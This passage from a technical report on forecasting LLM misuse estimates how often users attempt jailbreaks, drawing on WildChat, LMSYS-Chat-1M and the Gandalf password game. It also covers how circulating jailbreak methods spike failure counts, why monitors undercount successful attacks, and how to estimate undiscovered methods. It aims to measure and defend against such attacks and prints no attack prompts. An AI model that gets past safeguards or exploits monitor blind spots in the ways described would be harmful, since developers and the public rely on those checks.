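Public chat collections allow a more direct count. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) searched the million conversations in *WildChat* for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, many of which users had copied word for word from the internet, and found 9,845 uses. That is 0.95% of conversations if each use was in a different conversation, or 0.37% of the 2.6 million exchanges if each use was a separate exchange. At most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the IP addresses in the data, used any of the seven prompts.

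These counts leave out less common prompts and everyone who wrote their own, so they are likely too low for WildChat as a whole. They are probably too high for most commercial products, because WildChat was free and required no account, which would appeal to people who expected a ban elsewhere. The right ε also depends on the kind of failure. One of the two automatic classifiers that Zhao and colleagues used put 88.5% of the user messages it flagged as toxic in the sexual category. A forecaster interested in chemical weapons would need a much smaller ε than one interested in erotica.

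WildChat also provides an estimate of r₂ for copied methods. The success rates of the seven prompts ranged from 16% to 71%, counting an answer as a success if either classifier flagged it, and averaged about 52% when weighted by use. A 30% success rate for a circulating method is therefore realistic for the models of 2023 and 2024, although stronger safeguards may have lowered it since.

A few heavy users can largely determine ε. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that 2% of the users who wrote fiction in WildChat produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Keeping only one conversation per user cut fiction's share of the data from 34% to 7.1%. Jailbreaking could be just as concentrated. In the counts by Zhao and colleagues, 211 users sent the most frequently used prompt about 18 times each, and 531 users sent the prompt with the most users about four times each. If a handful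 of people send most of the attacks, ε can change greatly when one of them stops.

User counts from WildChat are rough. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) links the dataset's conversations by scrambled IP addresses and warns that this identifies individuals far less reliably than account logins do. People in an office may share one address, and one person may use several.

The other large public collection contains even more conversations that look like attacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published it in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, using a million conversations from a website where visitors could try 25 models. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automatic moderation tool flagged any of the user's messages. By this measure, attempts made up 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 5.0% with GPT-4 and 22.8% with Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model. The tool also flagged something the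 model wrote in 95% of the attempts on Vicuna-33B, compared with 30% for GPT-4.

The tenfold range on one website suggests that ε can depend on the model. Users may have gone back to Vicuna-33B because it did what they asked. If so, a poorly defended model has both a higher r₂ and a higher ε, and a forecaster who takes ε from a well-defended model will underestimate attacks on it. But the pattern does not hold for every model in the data, and automated scripts may account for some of it. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that looked like batch submissions.

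Visitors to that website also came to test and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) points out that such sessions contain many adversarial and explicit prompts, especially near the start. These sessions are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, such as asking for help with a spreadsheet.

A deeper problem is that flagging a message doesn't reliably identify an attack. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) labelled 2.2 million conversations by toxicity and counted any with a toxic user message as a jailbreak attempt, so an angry customer would count. The researchers also read a sample of conversations from hacking conferences and a site for sharing unusual chats. Most were not jailbreak attempts, and many were general knowledge questions or tests of what the system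 could do, perhaps in preparation for an attack. Toxicity labels therefore miss much of what searching users send.

The choice of classifier also makes a large difference. In WildChat, one classifier flagged 8.1% of user messages and another flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. At least one of them flagged 10.5%.

### What companies report

Companies publish counts of banned accounts, but these may not be a better guide. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026. Earlier editions reported 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 for January to June 2025 (August 2025 edition). The number rose more than sixteenfold in a year.

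The ban counts do not show that ε rose sixteenfold. The 2026 figure covers misuse of the models, breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, while the August 2025 edition mentioned only violations of the usage policy. Better detection or a wave of automatic sign-ups would also raise the count. Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts or queries alongside these figures, so they cannot be converted into a share of either. Some bans were also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

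A safeguard's flag rate, the share of queries that it blocks, looks closer to what the forecaster needs. Cunningham and colleagues report that their four classifier systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's real traffic. But a flag rate mixes up three quantities:

f = (1 − ε) · a + ε · h

In this formula, f is the flag rate, a is the share of ordinary queries that the safeguard flags by mistake, and h is the share of searching and copying users' queries that it flags. Solving for ε gives

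ε = (f − a) / (h − a)

Suppose f is 0.05% and h is 50%. Then ε is about one in 5,000 if the false-alarm rate a is 0.040%, but about one in 50,000 if a is 0.049%. Changing a by less than 0.01 percentage points changes ε tenfold, and few developers will know a that precisely.

Checking the flagged queries by hand removes the false alarms, but it does not show how many attacks got through. For example, if a new method spreads and ε rises tenfold, but the safeguard now catches 5% of attackers' queries instead of 50%, ε · h does not change and the developer would see the same number of flags as before.

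The developer also chooses the flag rate to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat. A stricter threshold would have raised the flag rate even if the users had stayed the same.

A random sample of accounts, weighted towards heavy users and then corrected for the weighting, would give a better estimate of ε. Reviewers would read whole sessions and decide whether the person was trying to cause the failure in question. This would take a lot of reviewing, because if ε is one in 10,000, a plain random sample of 10,000 queries would contain only one query from such a person on average. Reviewers would also miss attackers whose sessions look innocent. For most forecasts, a range for ε that covers a factor of ten or a hundred reflects the uncertainty better than a single value.

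### Why the average misleads

For example, a model might answer a billion queries a month, with a failure rate of one in 10 million for ordinary users. If ε is one in 10,000, searching and copying users send 100,000 of those queries.

Suppose users searching for failures send 100,000 queries a month and succeed once in 100,000 queries when no working method is circulating. They cause one failure a month, and ordinary users cause 100. If a method that works 30% of the time is circulating, the same queries cause 30,000 failures.

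Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a method will be circulating in a given month. The average forecast is

100 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30,000 ≈ 6,100

In this model, four months in five have about 100 failures and one in five has about 30,100. The average of 6,100 is about 60 times the number of failures in a typical month, but only about a fifth of the number in a month when a method spreads. A support team with enough people for 6,100 failures would usually have almost nothing to do, and would be overwhelmed in the other months.

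The average is still the right number for some purposes. If each failure costs the developer $10, the long-run cost is about $61,000 a month, and an insurer could base a premium on it. But anyone who has to plan for a particular month should see both states:

- With no working method in circulation (80% chance), about 100 failures, nearly all from ordinary users.
- With a working method in circulation (20% chance), about 30,000 failures, nearly all from attacks.

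The 20% can come from the discovery and spread rates in the previous two sections. If a method that spreads widely appears once every nine months on average, and each works for two months, then the average number in circulation at any time is 2/9. If methods appear independently, the chance that at least one is circulating is 1 − e^(−2/9), or 20%. Blocking each method after one month instead of two would reduce this to about 11%.

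Since ε is so uncertain, the forecast should include several values of it. This sensitivity table gives total failures per month, with everything else as before:

| Share of queries from searching and copying users (ε) | No method circulates | A method circulates | Average, 5% chance of circulation | Average, 20% chance of circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3,100 | 250 | 700 |
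| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 30,100 | 1,600 | 6,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 300,100 | 15,100 | 60,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 199 | 3,000,100 | 150,200 | 600,200 |

In a quiet month, raising ε a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, adds only ten failures. A developer who cares mainly about quiet months can therefore use a rough guess for ε. When a method circulates, failures rise in proportion to ε, so the accuracy of the guess matters a great deal.

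The two states may also need different values of ε, because a popular method attracts people who would never have searched for one. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 in the quiet state and one in 1,000 once a method becomes public. The forecast is then 101 failures in the quiet state (second row) and 300,100 in the public state (third row). Using the quiet state's ε for both would make the public state's forecast about ten times too low.

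The ordinary rate is also uncertain, but not by enough here to make the two states hard to tell apart. Even an outside auditor who has to rely on WildChat can usually estimate such rates closely enough. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within about 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11, of the real rate. With an error that large, the forecast for the quiet month could be anywhere from nine to 1,100 failures, still far below 30,000. The ordinary rate can also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of that variation.

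### When one failure is too many

For a serious enough failure, such as real help with a biological weapon, the most important number may be the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. That chance depends on whether attackers succeed for separate reasons or for the same one.

Suppose 20 people each have a 5% chance of getting such help within a year. The expected number of successful people is 20 × 0.05, or one. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

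1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If all 20 searching users depend on one shared method, and that method has a 5% chance of appearing, the chance of at least one success is only 5%. If the method does appear, all 20 succeed, so the expected number of successes is again one.

Most real cases will be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance that a shared method appears and works for everyone. For the total to stay at 5% each, every person must have about a 2.6% chance of succeeding alone when there is no such method. The three cases compare as follows:

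| How the attackers succeed | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 64% | Practically zero |
| Half through a shared method, half alone | 1 | 42% | 2.5% |
| Only through a shared method | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Which case is worst depends on the harm. If one success would be a catastrophe and further ones would add little harm, independent attackers are far more dangerous. If emergency services could handle one incident but not 20 at once, the shared method may be worse. A forecast that reports only the expected number of successes does not distinguish these cases.

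Uncertainty about the safeguards has a similar effect to a shared method. A forecaster might give each of 20 attackers a 5% chance of success because the safeguards are equally likely to be strong, with a 0.1% chance of success, or weak, with a 9.9% chance. The attackers work separately but face the same safeguards, so the chance of at least one success is about 2% if the safeguards are strong and 88% if they are weak, which averages to 45%. Multiplying 0.95 by itself 20 times and subtracting the result from 1 gives 64%, which is correct only if the forecaster is sure of the 5%.

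Dependence among attackers also makes a fast response to the first success more valuable, provided that the first success does not do all the harm. If 20 attackers share a method, the other 19 are likely to succeed soon after the first unless the developer blocks the method or restricts access, whereas one success among independent attackers is little evidence about whether the others will succeed.

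### Floods from two causes

Hydrologists have long had to combine two sources of extreme events. Some rivers flood both when snow melts in spring and when tropical storms arrive in autumn. If snowmelt caused the largest flood in 45 years of a 50-year record and storms caused it in the other five, a single curve fitted to all 50 floods would mostly describe snowmelt. It could badly underestimate storm floods, which may be the largest of all.

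The usual remedy is to fit a separate distribution to each cause. Let F₁(x) be the chance that the year's largest snowmelt flood stays below height x, and F₂(x) the same chance for storms. If the two causes are independent, the chance that the largest flood of the year stays below x is

F(x) = F₁(x) · F₂(x)

For example, if snowmelt overtops a flood wall in 1% of years and storms do so in 4%, the chance of a year without flooding is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95%.

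The distributions are multiplied because the wall has to withstand both causes in the same year. The weighted average at the start of this section applies to a single query, which comes from one group or the other. Weighting yearly maximums by ε would be a serious error, because even the rarest group has a full year to produce its maximum.

A developer of the invented model might want to know the chance of a year in which no day has more than 100 failures. Ordinary users cause about three failures a day, but suppose a faulty update or other accident gives them a 5% chance of causing more than 100 on at least one day of the year. A circulating method causes about 1,000 failures a day, so attackers stay below 100 only if no method is circulating at any point in the year. The chance that none is circulating at the start is 80%, and the chance that none appears in the next 12 months is e^(−12/9),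 or 26%, which gives a combined chance of 21%. The chance that neither group causes more than 100 failures on any day is 0.95 × 0.21, or about 20%.

Treating each month as an independent 20% risk would have put the chance of a year with no bad months from attackers at 0.8¹², or 7%. That is too low because bad months cluster when an attack method lasts two months.

Multiplying the two groups' chances of a year with no bad days gives the wrong answer if one event affects both groups. A faulty update could both make the model fail more often for ordinary users and weaken its safeguards. Bad days from the two causes would tend to fall in the same years, so the chance of a year with no bad days would be higher than the product.

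### Keeping attackers and users in separate sessions

D-SEC, the threat model in which Pfister and colleagues draw attackers and legitimate users from separate distributions, also combines the two groups in one number. It scores a defence by

V = (1 − λ) · Q + λ · R

where Q measures security, for example by the attacker failure rate, and R measures usefulness, for example by the session completion rate. The formula looks like the weighted average above, but λ has nothing to do with traffic. It expresses how much the developer cares about usefulness compared with security.

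Suppose defence A stops 90% of attacker sessions and leaves 99% of ordinary sessions undisturbed, while defence B stops 97% and leaves 90% undisturbed. If the developer gives both goals equal weight, A scores higher, at 0.945 to B's 0.935. If λ, the weight on ordinary sessions, is 0.1, B scores higher, at 0.963 to A's 0.909. To forecast how many failures will occur, the developer also needs the number of sessions in each group. With 1,000 attacker sessions and a million ordinary ones a month, A would allow 100 successful attacks and disturb 10,000 ordinary sessions, while B would allow 30 and disturb 100,000.

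The attacker data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In an autumn 2024 experiment, Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players to different models and tasks, and varied the order of three of the defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in about five weeks. Players need the password to advance, so the game records each success without an AI grader.

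Analysing whole sessions lets forecasters test defences that a per-query rate can't describe, such as ending a session after a set number of blocked prompts. With a limit of three, this defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the other defences combined. But it also cut off ordinary users whose harmless requests looked suspicious several times.

The experiment also bears on shared causes. When Pfister and colleagues sent players' final prompts to three defences separately, all three blocked the same prompt only 14.5% of the time. Combining the defences helped because they often failed on different attacks. If they had all failed on the same attacks, a second and third defence would have added nothing. Among players who reached the level that combined all the defences, 2.9% to 6.4% beat it, depending on the task.

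There is much less data on ordinary use, only 1,000 prompts from a public dataset and 60 that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks. Each session had one prompt, and the researchers built longer sessions by joining unrelated prompts. For most defences, the share of undisturbed sessions differed greatly between the two sets, so a developer has to use queries from its own product. Gandalf also can't be used to estimate ε, because everyone who plays it is an attacker. Its success rates are useful for estimating r₂ only if real attackers resemble people who play a password game for fun.

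### From red-team effort to expected harm

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues avoids ε entirely. It counts attempts to cause serious harm instead of queries, and asks how often they would succeed. Its formula for the expected harm per year is

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral averages the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience.

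The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the AI assistant, for an assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with its safeguards. Experts estimate the first two using tests of what the model can do. For the third, the developer uses the red team's results to work out how much the safeguards slow novices down. If a stage of the project would take one month without safeguards, and evading them for the necessary requests adds two months, a novice facing safeguards has the same chance of success after three months as a novice without them has after one.

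Here is an invented example with three kinds of novice. The last three columns give the chance of success:

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.26% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

With 20 attempts a year, we should expect 0.05 successes a year without the assistant, 0.82 with an unprotected assistant and 0.16 with a protected one. Releasing the protected assistant therefore adds 0.11 successes a year, or about one every nine years. Multiplying this by D gives the expected damage, which the developer compares with a limit set in advance. The paper's formula for the world without an assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since the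 text defines a separate curve for the case without an assistant.

The 10% of novices who would spend a year contribute 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points of risk in the last column. An error in f(t) for large t, where evidence is scarcest, therefore matters more than an error about the typical novice.

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of independent attempts each year. The expected harm would be the same without independence, because it is the sum of the expected harm from each attempt. The chance of at least one success would change, as it did for the 20 attackers above. Anyone who wants to estimate that chance with this model has to account for shared methods separately.

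Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In the example above, expected successes would eventually rise from 0.16 to 0.82 a year. The rise would take time because novices would still need weeks or months to finish their attempts. In the paper's own simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that could respond within one month would be in time.

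The acceptable delay depends on the kind of harm. If someone could do great damage after a few requests in one afternoon, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. Their simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. This seems optimistic, because news that a model will now help with anything could attract people who had not tried before, just as a public method raises ε.

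They describe the model as a toy with very uncertain inputs. It is more useful for finding out which inputs matter than for producing a precise number. Its main advantage over a query rate is that it accounts for attackers' alternatives by excluding successes they would have had without the assistant.

### Whether attack probabilities can be fixed inputs

All these calculations take some measure of attackers' behaviour as given, whether it is ε, the 20% chance that a method circulates or the number of attempts a year. Risk analysts argued for years about whether this is legitimate when attackers can see the defences and respond.

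The argument began with bioterrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked biological threats using an event tree, a diagram in which each branch has a probability. The National Academies' diagram of the tree shows branches for how often an attack would begin, which target the attackers would select and which biological agent they would use. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, as an engineer might for a chain of valve failures.

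A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It found mathematical and statistical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and more basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. One part of the review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, argues that event trees alone are not enough to model intelligent adversaries, who, unlike mechanical parts, make decisions to achieve their objectives.

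Fixed inputs can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 attackers are divided evenly between two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, so ten are expected to succeed. The developer then closes one route. With fixed inputs, 50 attackers keep trying the closed route and the forecast falls to five successes. If those 50 switch to the open route instead, the expected number of successes is still ten.

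Fixed inputs can also make a defence look too weak. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 and succeeds half the time, and the value that potential attackers place on success is spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Attacking is worthwhile for the 60% who value success at more than $40,000, so 30% of all potential attackers succeed. A new safeguard then halves the chance of success to 25%. If the forecast keeps the share who attack fixed at 60%, it predicts that 15% will succeed. But attacking is now worthwhile only for the 20% who value success at more than $80,000, so 5% succeed. Of the 25-point drop, 20 points come from people who no longer attack and 5 from attacks that the safeguard stops.

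Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues answered the committee in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that no single method is likely to be enough for terrorism, and that probabilistic analysis should remain one of those in use. Their argument has force because officials have to divide a budget between threats even if nobody can model the attackers well, and that decision depends on assumed probabilities whether or not anyone states them. An event tree at least makes those assumptions visible. Experts can also give a different probability for each defence under consideration, which answers part of the objection.

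In 2009, Louis Anthony Cox pointed out limits of conventional risk analysis in security. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), he and Gerald Brown stressed that attackers may know things the defender does not. An expert with an excellent record might give an attack a 1% chance because most such attacks fail. That estimate is of no use against someone who has just found a method that works, because they will act on that knowledge.

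Despite the defence by Ezell and colleagues, a narrower form of the critics' main point still holds. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) states it as a requirement that the probability of an event depend on the defender's own actions. A probability estimated for today's defences may be adequate now but wrong as soon as they change.

Game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what others will do, is an obvious alternative. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) repeats the common complaints that standard game theory assumes each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and that its solutions tend to be too cautious. A developer rarely knows what a jailbreaker wants, let alone what the jailbreaker believes about the developer.

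Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, tries to keep the attacker's reasoning without that assumption. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), it uses subjective probability distributions for an adversary's unknown preferences, beliefs and capabilities. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies it to a case in which the defender first installs safeguards and the attacker sees them before choosing. The calculation has four steps:

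1. The defender lists the attacker's options, including doing nothing, and writes down what each would cost, gain and have as its chance of success under a given set of safeguards.
2. Since the defender does not know these values, each gets a probability distribution instead of a single number.
3. A computer draws one value from each distribution and finds the option with the highest expected benefit for the attacker. It repeats this thousands of times.
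4. The share of draws in which an option comes out best is the probability that the attacker will choose it.

The defender then repeats the calculation for other safeguards. In the example with the $20,000 attack, 60% of simulated attackers would go ahead under the old safeguard and 20% under the new one. If the defender added a second target to the list of options, the simulation would also show how many attackers switch to it instead of giving up.

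Modelling the attacker's choice lets forecasters estimate how a new safeguard would change the probability of an attack, and other people can criticise and test that estimate. An expert's direct estimate of 60% contains no information about the safeguard's effect. However, the model replaces one guess with several. Nobody has good data on how much a jailbreak is worth to the people who look for one, and someone who does it for fun or reputation may not make the trade-offs the model assumes. If the guesses about motives are poor, the resulting attack probability may be no better than the expert's direct estimate.

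Fixed inputs are usually defensible for a forecast of the next month if safeguards, prices and rival models stay the same. The recent data already reflect how attackers respond to those conditions, and an elaborate model of their motives would probably add more error than it removed. When the forecast is meant to help a developer choose between safeguards, each option needs its own ε and its own chance that a method circulates. Using one row of the sensitivity table for every option would assume that attackers don't respond to the change in safeguards.

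## Checking and revising the forecast after release

A forecast that covers both ordinary and searching users can be right in total but badly wrong about one group. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 failures in a month from ordinary users and 10 from searching and copying users, and then counts 950 and 60. Both totals are 1,010, but searching and copying users caused six times as many failures as expected.

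### Scoring each group

A logarithmic score measures how improbable a forecast made the outcome. If the forecast is λ failures, the developer counts k, and failures occur independently, the penalty is

k · ln(k/λ) − k + λ

A forecast that matches the count exactly has a penalty of zero. A penalty of 2.3 means that the forecast made the outcome ten times less probable than a perfect forecast would have. In the example:

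| Users | Forecast | Count | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 950 | 1.3 |
| Searching and copying | 10 | 60 | 57.5 |
| All | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |

If all 60 failures came from one copied method, the figure of 57.5 overstates the surprise, so the developer should also score the number of separate methods.

Adding up the groups' penalties can hide errors too, because common failures dominate the sum. If the developer had expected 0.1 failures from attacks and counted one, that tenfold error would have a penalty of only 1.4, about the same as the 5% error for ordinary users. Similarly, the GPT-5.4 forecasts by Williams and colleagues were too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for fabricated facts. By the formula above, the penalty per 100,000 replies is about 2.5 for extremism and 105 for fabricated facts.

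The share of queries that come from attackers (ε) and their success rate (r₂) also need separate checks. If ε is ten times higher than forecast and r₂ is ten times lower, the number of failures will match the forecast, but the developer will have misjudged both the attackers and the safeguards. Sorting failures into groups can also introduce errors. If reviewers mistake 1% of the ordinary failures in the example for attacks, they add about ten to the attack count, as many as the developer expected from attacks all month.

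A forecast with two states needs one score for the probability of each state and another for the count within that state. No single month can refute a 20% chance that a jailbreak is circulating. With the numbers in the previous section, there was a 21% chance that no jailbreak would circulate for even a whole year.

Forecasters should keep their original figures even after correcting them. When Williams and colleagues looked at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, they found that they had registered one of GPT-5.2's failure rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistake changed their method's average performance from slightly better than assuming no change to slightly worse. They published both results, so readers can see how much the correction mattered.

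### Few published comparisons

Few developers have published a forecast of misuse and later compared it with what they observed. Deployment Simulation makes this comparison for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The closest example for users who search for failures comes from Anthropic and is much less precise.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covered models with extra protection against misuse for weapons. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for these models would be available on at most 10–20% of days. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025.

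This is some evidence that the true figure was lower than one day in ten. Suppose such jailbreaks appear at random and each stays available for ten days. If one were available on one day in ten, a new one would appear about every 100 days, and the chance of seeing none in nine months would be about 7%. But the words "or less" mean that no low outcome could have counted against the forecast. A central estimate, such as 5% of days, would have been easier to score.

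Anthropic was too optimistic about how quickly it could fix jailbreaks. In 2025 it expected to fix many within one to ten days, and in tests it needed only 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier. The 2026 report says that jailbreaks found privately, through the bounty and outside red-teaming, took longer to fix than the company had hoped, but does not say how long.

Developers more often publish case studies. A threat-intelligence report from Anthropic (2026) describes some of the misuse the company detected between December 2025 and August 2026. Forecasters can learn about attackers from such case studies, but they can't use a selection of detected cases to score a forecast rate.

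### Why observed failures undercount

Repeated failed attacks leave a record of refusals, but a user who succeeds has good reason to avoid notice. Monitors also tend to miss the same attacks that safeguards miss, especially if the developer trained both on the same examples.

Suppose users make 1,000 attacks and the safeguards block 900. The monitor flags all 900 blocked attacks and 30 of the 100 successful ones, so it catches 93% of all attacks but only 30% of the successful ones. A developer who sees 30 successful attacks and assumes that the monitor catches 93% of them will estimate that about 32 attacks succeeded, less than a third of the true number.

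The developer can measure the second percentage by running the monitor on sessions in which red-team members are known to have succeeded. Anthropic planned to do this with its bounty participants in 2025, and also thought monitoring after the fact might be a way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this monitoring because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It also relied on outside firms to look for jailbreaks in private online spaces. The firms found none, but Anthropic acknowledged that they may have failed to get into the right spaces.

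Sometimes the safeguards are not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Nothing suggests that all of them were looking for failures, but a count of blocked queries would have been zero whatever they asked. A developer should therefore report both how many failures its monitors found and how much traffic they covered.

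Using the same grader before and after release can hide another undercount. If the grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast and the count can both be 50 when the true number is 100.

Recent months can also look better than they were because developers take time to discover methods. Suppose past records show that developers discover only 40% of methods within a month of their first use. If a developer knows of four methods first used last month, the best estimate of the total is ten.

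### Estimating the methods on neither list

Capture–recapture, a technique that ecologists use to count animals, estimates what two incomplete lists have both missed. Suppose monitoring finds 40 jailbreak methods, outside reports find 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer knows of 55 different methods. Monitoring found 10 of the 25 methods in the outside reports, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all methods, the total is

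40 × 25 / 10 = 100

and 45 methods are on neither list.

This calculation assumes that a method on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, the same easy cases tend to reach both. Here is one way to get the same counts from 200 methods:

| Methods | True number | Found by monitoring | Found by outside reports | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 40 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
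| Hard to notice | 160 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

Monitoring found 60% of the easy methods and 10% of the hard ones, which is 20% of all methods. Comparing the two lists gives 40% instead, because the outside reports contain mostly easy methods. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct totals of 40 easy and 160 hard methods. But the developer would have to know which methods were hard to notice, and the estimate of 160 depends on a single method that appeared on both lists.

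*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) addresses this problem for killings by US police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two lists to estimate 7,427 killings over eight years. Killings that attracted media attention were probably more likely to reach both lists, which would make that figure too low. Two lists alone can't show how strongly they depend on each other, so Lum and Ball used estimates of this dependence from lists of killings in five other countries, which raised the total to about 10,000.

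A forecaster can make the same adjustment with an odds ratio θ, which states how many times higher the odds of being on one list are for methods on the other. In the example, 30 methods are only on the monitoring list and 15 are only in outside reports, so the number on neither is

θ × 30 × 15 / 10 = 45θ

The total is 100 methods if θ is 1, meaning the lists are independent, 145 if θ is 2, and 190 if θ is 3. Lum and Ball's adjusted total corresponds to a θ of about 2.4, which would give about 163 methods here. Jailbreak lists may depend on each other more or less than lists of killings do, so a range is safer than a single value.

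The estimate can also be too high. If the developer fixes a method as soon as monitoring finds it, outsiders have less time to discover it, and fewer methods appear on both lists. Disagreement about what counts as the same method has a similar effect. If stricter matching cut the overlap from 10 methods to 5, the estimate would double to 200. Anthropic has pointed out that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so the lists may also be compiled to different standards. Even with perfect matching and independent lists, chance could easily change the overlap to 7 or 13, which would give estimates of 143 or 77.

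A third list, perhaps from a bounty, would let the forecaster estimate the dependence between each pair of lists, provided the three have no further dependence as a group. But more lists cannot account for methods nobody has tried, because those methods cannot appear on any list.

### Updating a discovery rate

A Bayesian update combines an earlier estimate, called the prior, with new results. For a discovery rate λ, a gamma distribution is a convenient prior because its two parameters act like past data: a discoveries in b hours of searching. Its density is proportional to

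λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

By the Poisson formula used earlier for bounties, the chance of k discoveries in t new hours is proportional to λ^k · e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, now worth a + k discoveries in b + t hours, so the updated mean is

(a + k) / (b + t)

Suppose a forecaster has data from an older system, with five discoveries in 5,000 hours, and divides both figures by five because the safeguards have changed. The prior is then worth one discovery in 1,000 hours. The bounty on the newest of Anthropic's four classifier systems adds one discovery in 1,736 hours. The updated mean is two discoveries in 2,736 hours, or about 0.73 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 2.0.

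Other priors give different answers from the same bounty:

| Prior | Prior mean per 1,000 hours | Updated mean per 1,000 hours | Chance of no discovery in the next 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery in 100 hours | 10 | 1.09 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.17 | 63% |
| 0.1 in 100 hours | 1 | 0.60 | 34% |
| 10 in 10,000 hours | 1 | 0.94 | 8% |

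The updated means from the first three priors differ by a factor of more than six. With ten times as much data at the same rate (ten discoveries in 17,360 hours), those means would be 0.63, 0.60 and 0.40. Until that much data exists, a forecaster should publish the results for several priors. Readers can check the last column against the results of the next 3,000 hours.

How much a single result should change a forecast depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe model would have performed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 prompts. Suppose a forecaster thinks that failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are equally likely. If the test finds no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If it finds one failure, the probability rises to about 61%. If the two possible rates are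 instead 1% and 0.5%, a test with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate much further, to about 7%.

Skilled attacks can provide the same evidence with far fewer attempts. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One unsuccessful campaign is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a model failure in the one-in-1,000 case. But if the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against the safe model, an unsuccessful campaign reveals little about whether the model is safe, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a test useful for updating a forecast.

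### Tracking the riskiest live query

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability in live traffic. The developer would estimate this probability from recent queries, refit the line through the highest scores, and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. In the earlier invented example, about one query in 47 million elicits the failure more than half the time. If users send a million queries a day from that source, the first such query should arrive after about 47 days.

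The highest value rises with the number of queries even when nothing else has changed. In the same example, it should be about 0.13 among 100,000 queries and 0.26 among a million. A fixed alarm at 0.2 would eventually go off just because there were more queries, so the developer should compare each new maximum with the line's forecast for that number of queries. A value of 0.9 among the first 100,000 would be practically impossible if the line were correct, and would suggest that someone had introduced a new method.

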